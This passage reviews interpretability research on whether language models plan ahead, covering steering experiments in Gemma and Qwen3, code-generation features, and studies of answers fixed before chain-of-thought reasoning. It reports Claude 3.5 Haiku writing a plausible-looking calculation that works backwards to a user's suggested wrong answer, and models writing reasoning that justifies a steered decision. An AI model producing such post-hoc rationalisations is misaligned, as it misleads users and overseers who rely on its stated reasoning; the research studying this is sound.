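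A smaller experiment with Gemma-3-27B addresses this problem. The model read "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and continued an answer that began "Now there". Steering the model towards the answer 1 at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of completions and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb can't explain the change of number.

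However, steering worked unusually well on the keys question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of answers but never changed the number, as would happen if the vector affected only the verb.

Answering questions also seems to depend on different parts of the model than rhyming does. The two attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B contribute little to its answers, and a head in layer 39 matters more. Hanna and Ameisen similarly doubt that Qwen3 has one general planning mechanism. They think models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with tasks that are common and matter most for the training loss.

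### Planning within a line of code

Code often requires a writer to know how an expression will end before starting it. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B, using the first 60 problems it solved from a collection of short Python problems. They labelled 24 of the solutions, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second value. It wrote `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` means the second value because Python counts from zero. A feature that promotes "1" was active at the word "sorted", eleven tokens before the model wrote the "1". When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket straight after "marks" instead of adding a comma, and the resulting code failed the problem's tests.

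This meets all their criteria for planning, but once the bracket is closed, the code has no place for a "1". The experiment shows that a feature related to "1" contributes to the model adding a sorting rule. The researchers could test whether the feature also determines which value the rule uses by replacing it with one for "0" and checking whether the model writes `x[0]`.

Nainani and colleagues found no rule for when the model plans. It switched between planning and improvisation on similar problems, and even from one token to the next. For example, in a problem about forming the largest number from a list of digits, they found a plan to call the `sort` function. At a later token in the same solution, subtracting the candidate features produced nonsensical output, so they couldn't label that token as planning or improvisation.

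They also gave the 24 problems to the base version of the model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. In one failure, features promoted both a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that didn't. Suppressing the minus sign's features made the base model write the correct formula. The researchers conclude that the base model could already plan, and that instruction training helps a model choose between plans. But there were few problems, and the planning ones may have been harder.

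### Steering a story towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 could prepare for a chosen word in ordinary prose. They took features they had found in couplets, such as the one for saying "night", and strengthened them at the start of children's stories. One story normally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature strengthened, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

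They counted a continuation as a full success if it contained the chosen word, made sense up to that point and adapted the preceding words to suit it. Larger models were better at producing the word and adapting the text, but only about 10% of the 14B model's continuations met all three conditions. "Recurring" is good evidence of adaptation because few nouns go with it, while "in the" is weaker evidence because hundreds of nouns could follow it. Even in the good cases, the text adapts to the word only a few tokens ahead.

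### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer example of working backwards in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

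In the attribution graph, features for the suggested "4" and for "5" lead to a feature for 4/5, which promotes the 8 in "0.8". Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so 0.8 alone wouldn't look suspicious. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. When asked for a square root it could calculate, Haiku gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

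Maar and colleagues regard this kind of rationalising as planning, because the model starts from an answer and writes steps that lead to it. Unlike in the rhyme, the goal is already in the prompt, so Haiku can attend to the "4" at any time and doesn't need to store it. Under Nainani and colleagues' rules, a target that already appears in the prompt would count as "can't say". The case is still strong evidence of the backward half of planning, because the prompt doesn't contain 0.8 and Haiku obtained it by reversing a multiplication. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, and the researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial.

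### Answers settled before the reasoning

Even without a hint, a model might settle on an answer before writing its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they act, decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the answer began, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the decision's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

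*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a different result for OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. On most datasets, its final answers were considerably harder to decode before it began reasoning than were those of ordinary instruction-trained models. Steering GPT-OSS towards the other answer reversed its answer hardly more often than steering it in an unrelated direction, although steering towards the other answer did work in the instruction-trained models. Steering was ineffective even on the one dataset where a probe predicted GPT-OSS's answers well. The paper suggests that reasoning models work out most of the answer in the written text.

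The two findings are compatible, since the question alone often shows whether a tool is needed, but finding the answer may require working through the problem. An early preference also need not control the result. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, but does not claim that this preference controls what the model finally writes.

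### How far ahead the evidence reaches

These experiments give good evidence that models plan a particular word at most about one line ahead. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' poems, injecting "rabbit" at the line break produced "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". "Rabbit" comes twelve words after the edit, and "hop and bounce" prepares for it. The "1" in the sorting problem is eleven tokens away. In the keys experiment, the span crossed from one sentence into the next, but the number came only a few words after the question mark.

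Nainani and colleagues report one much longer case, in which a feature on the word "find" in a problem's instructions promoted a "2" in a formula more than 160 tokens later. It would be risky to rely on this case, because their main text describes suppressing features for "2", while the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which already appears earlier in the code.

Decisions about whether to call a tool may reach further, across a whole passage of reasoning, but they don't determine the wording. For longer plans, most of the evidence is still about what information can be decoded, and that information can fade quickly with distance. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model generated series of random samples. Information about later tokens was present in almost every layer but declined sharply for tokens further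 ahead.
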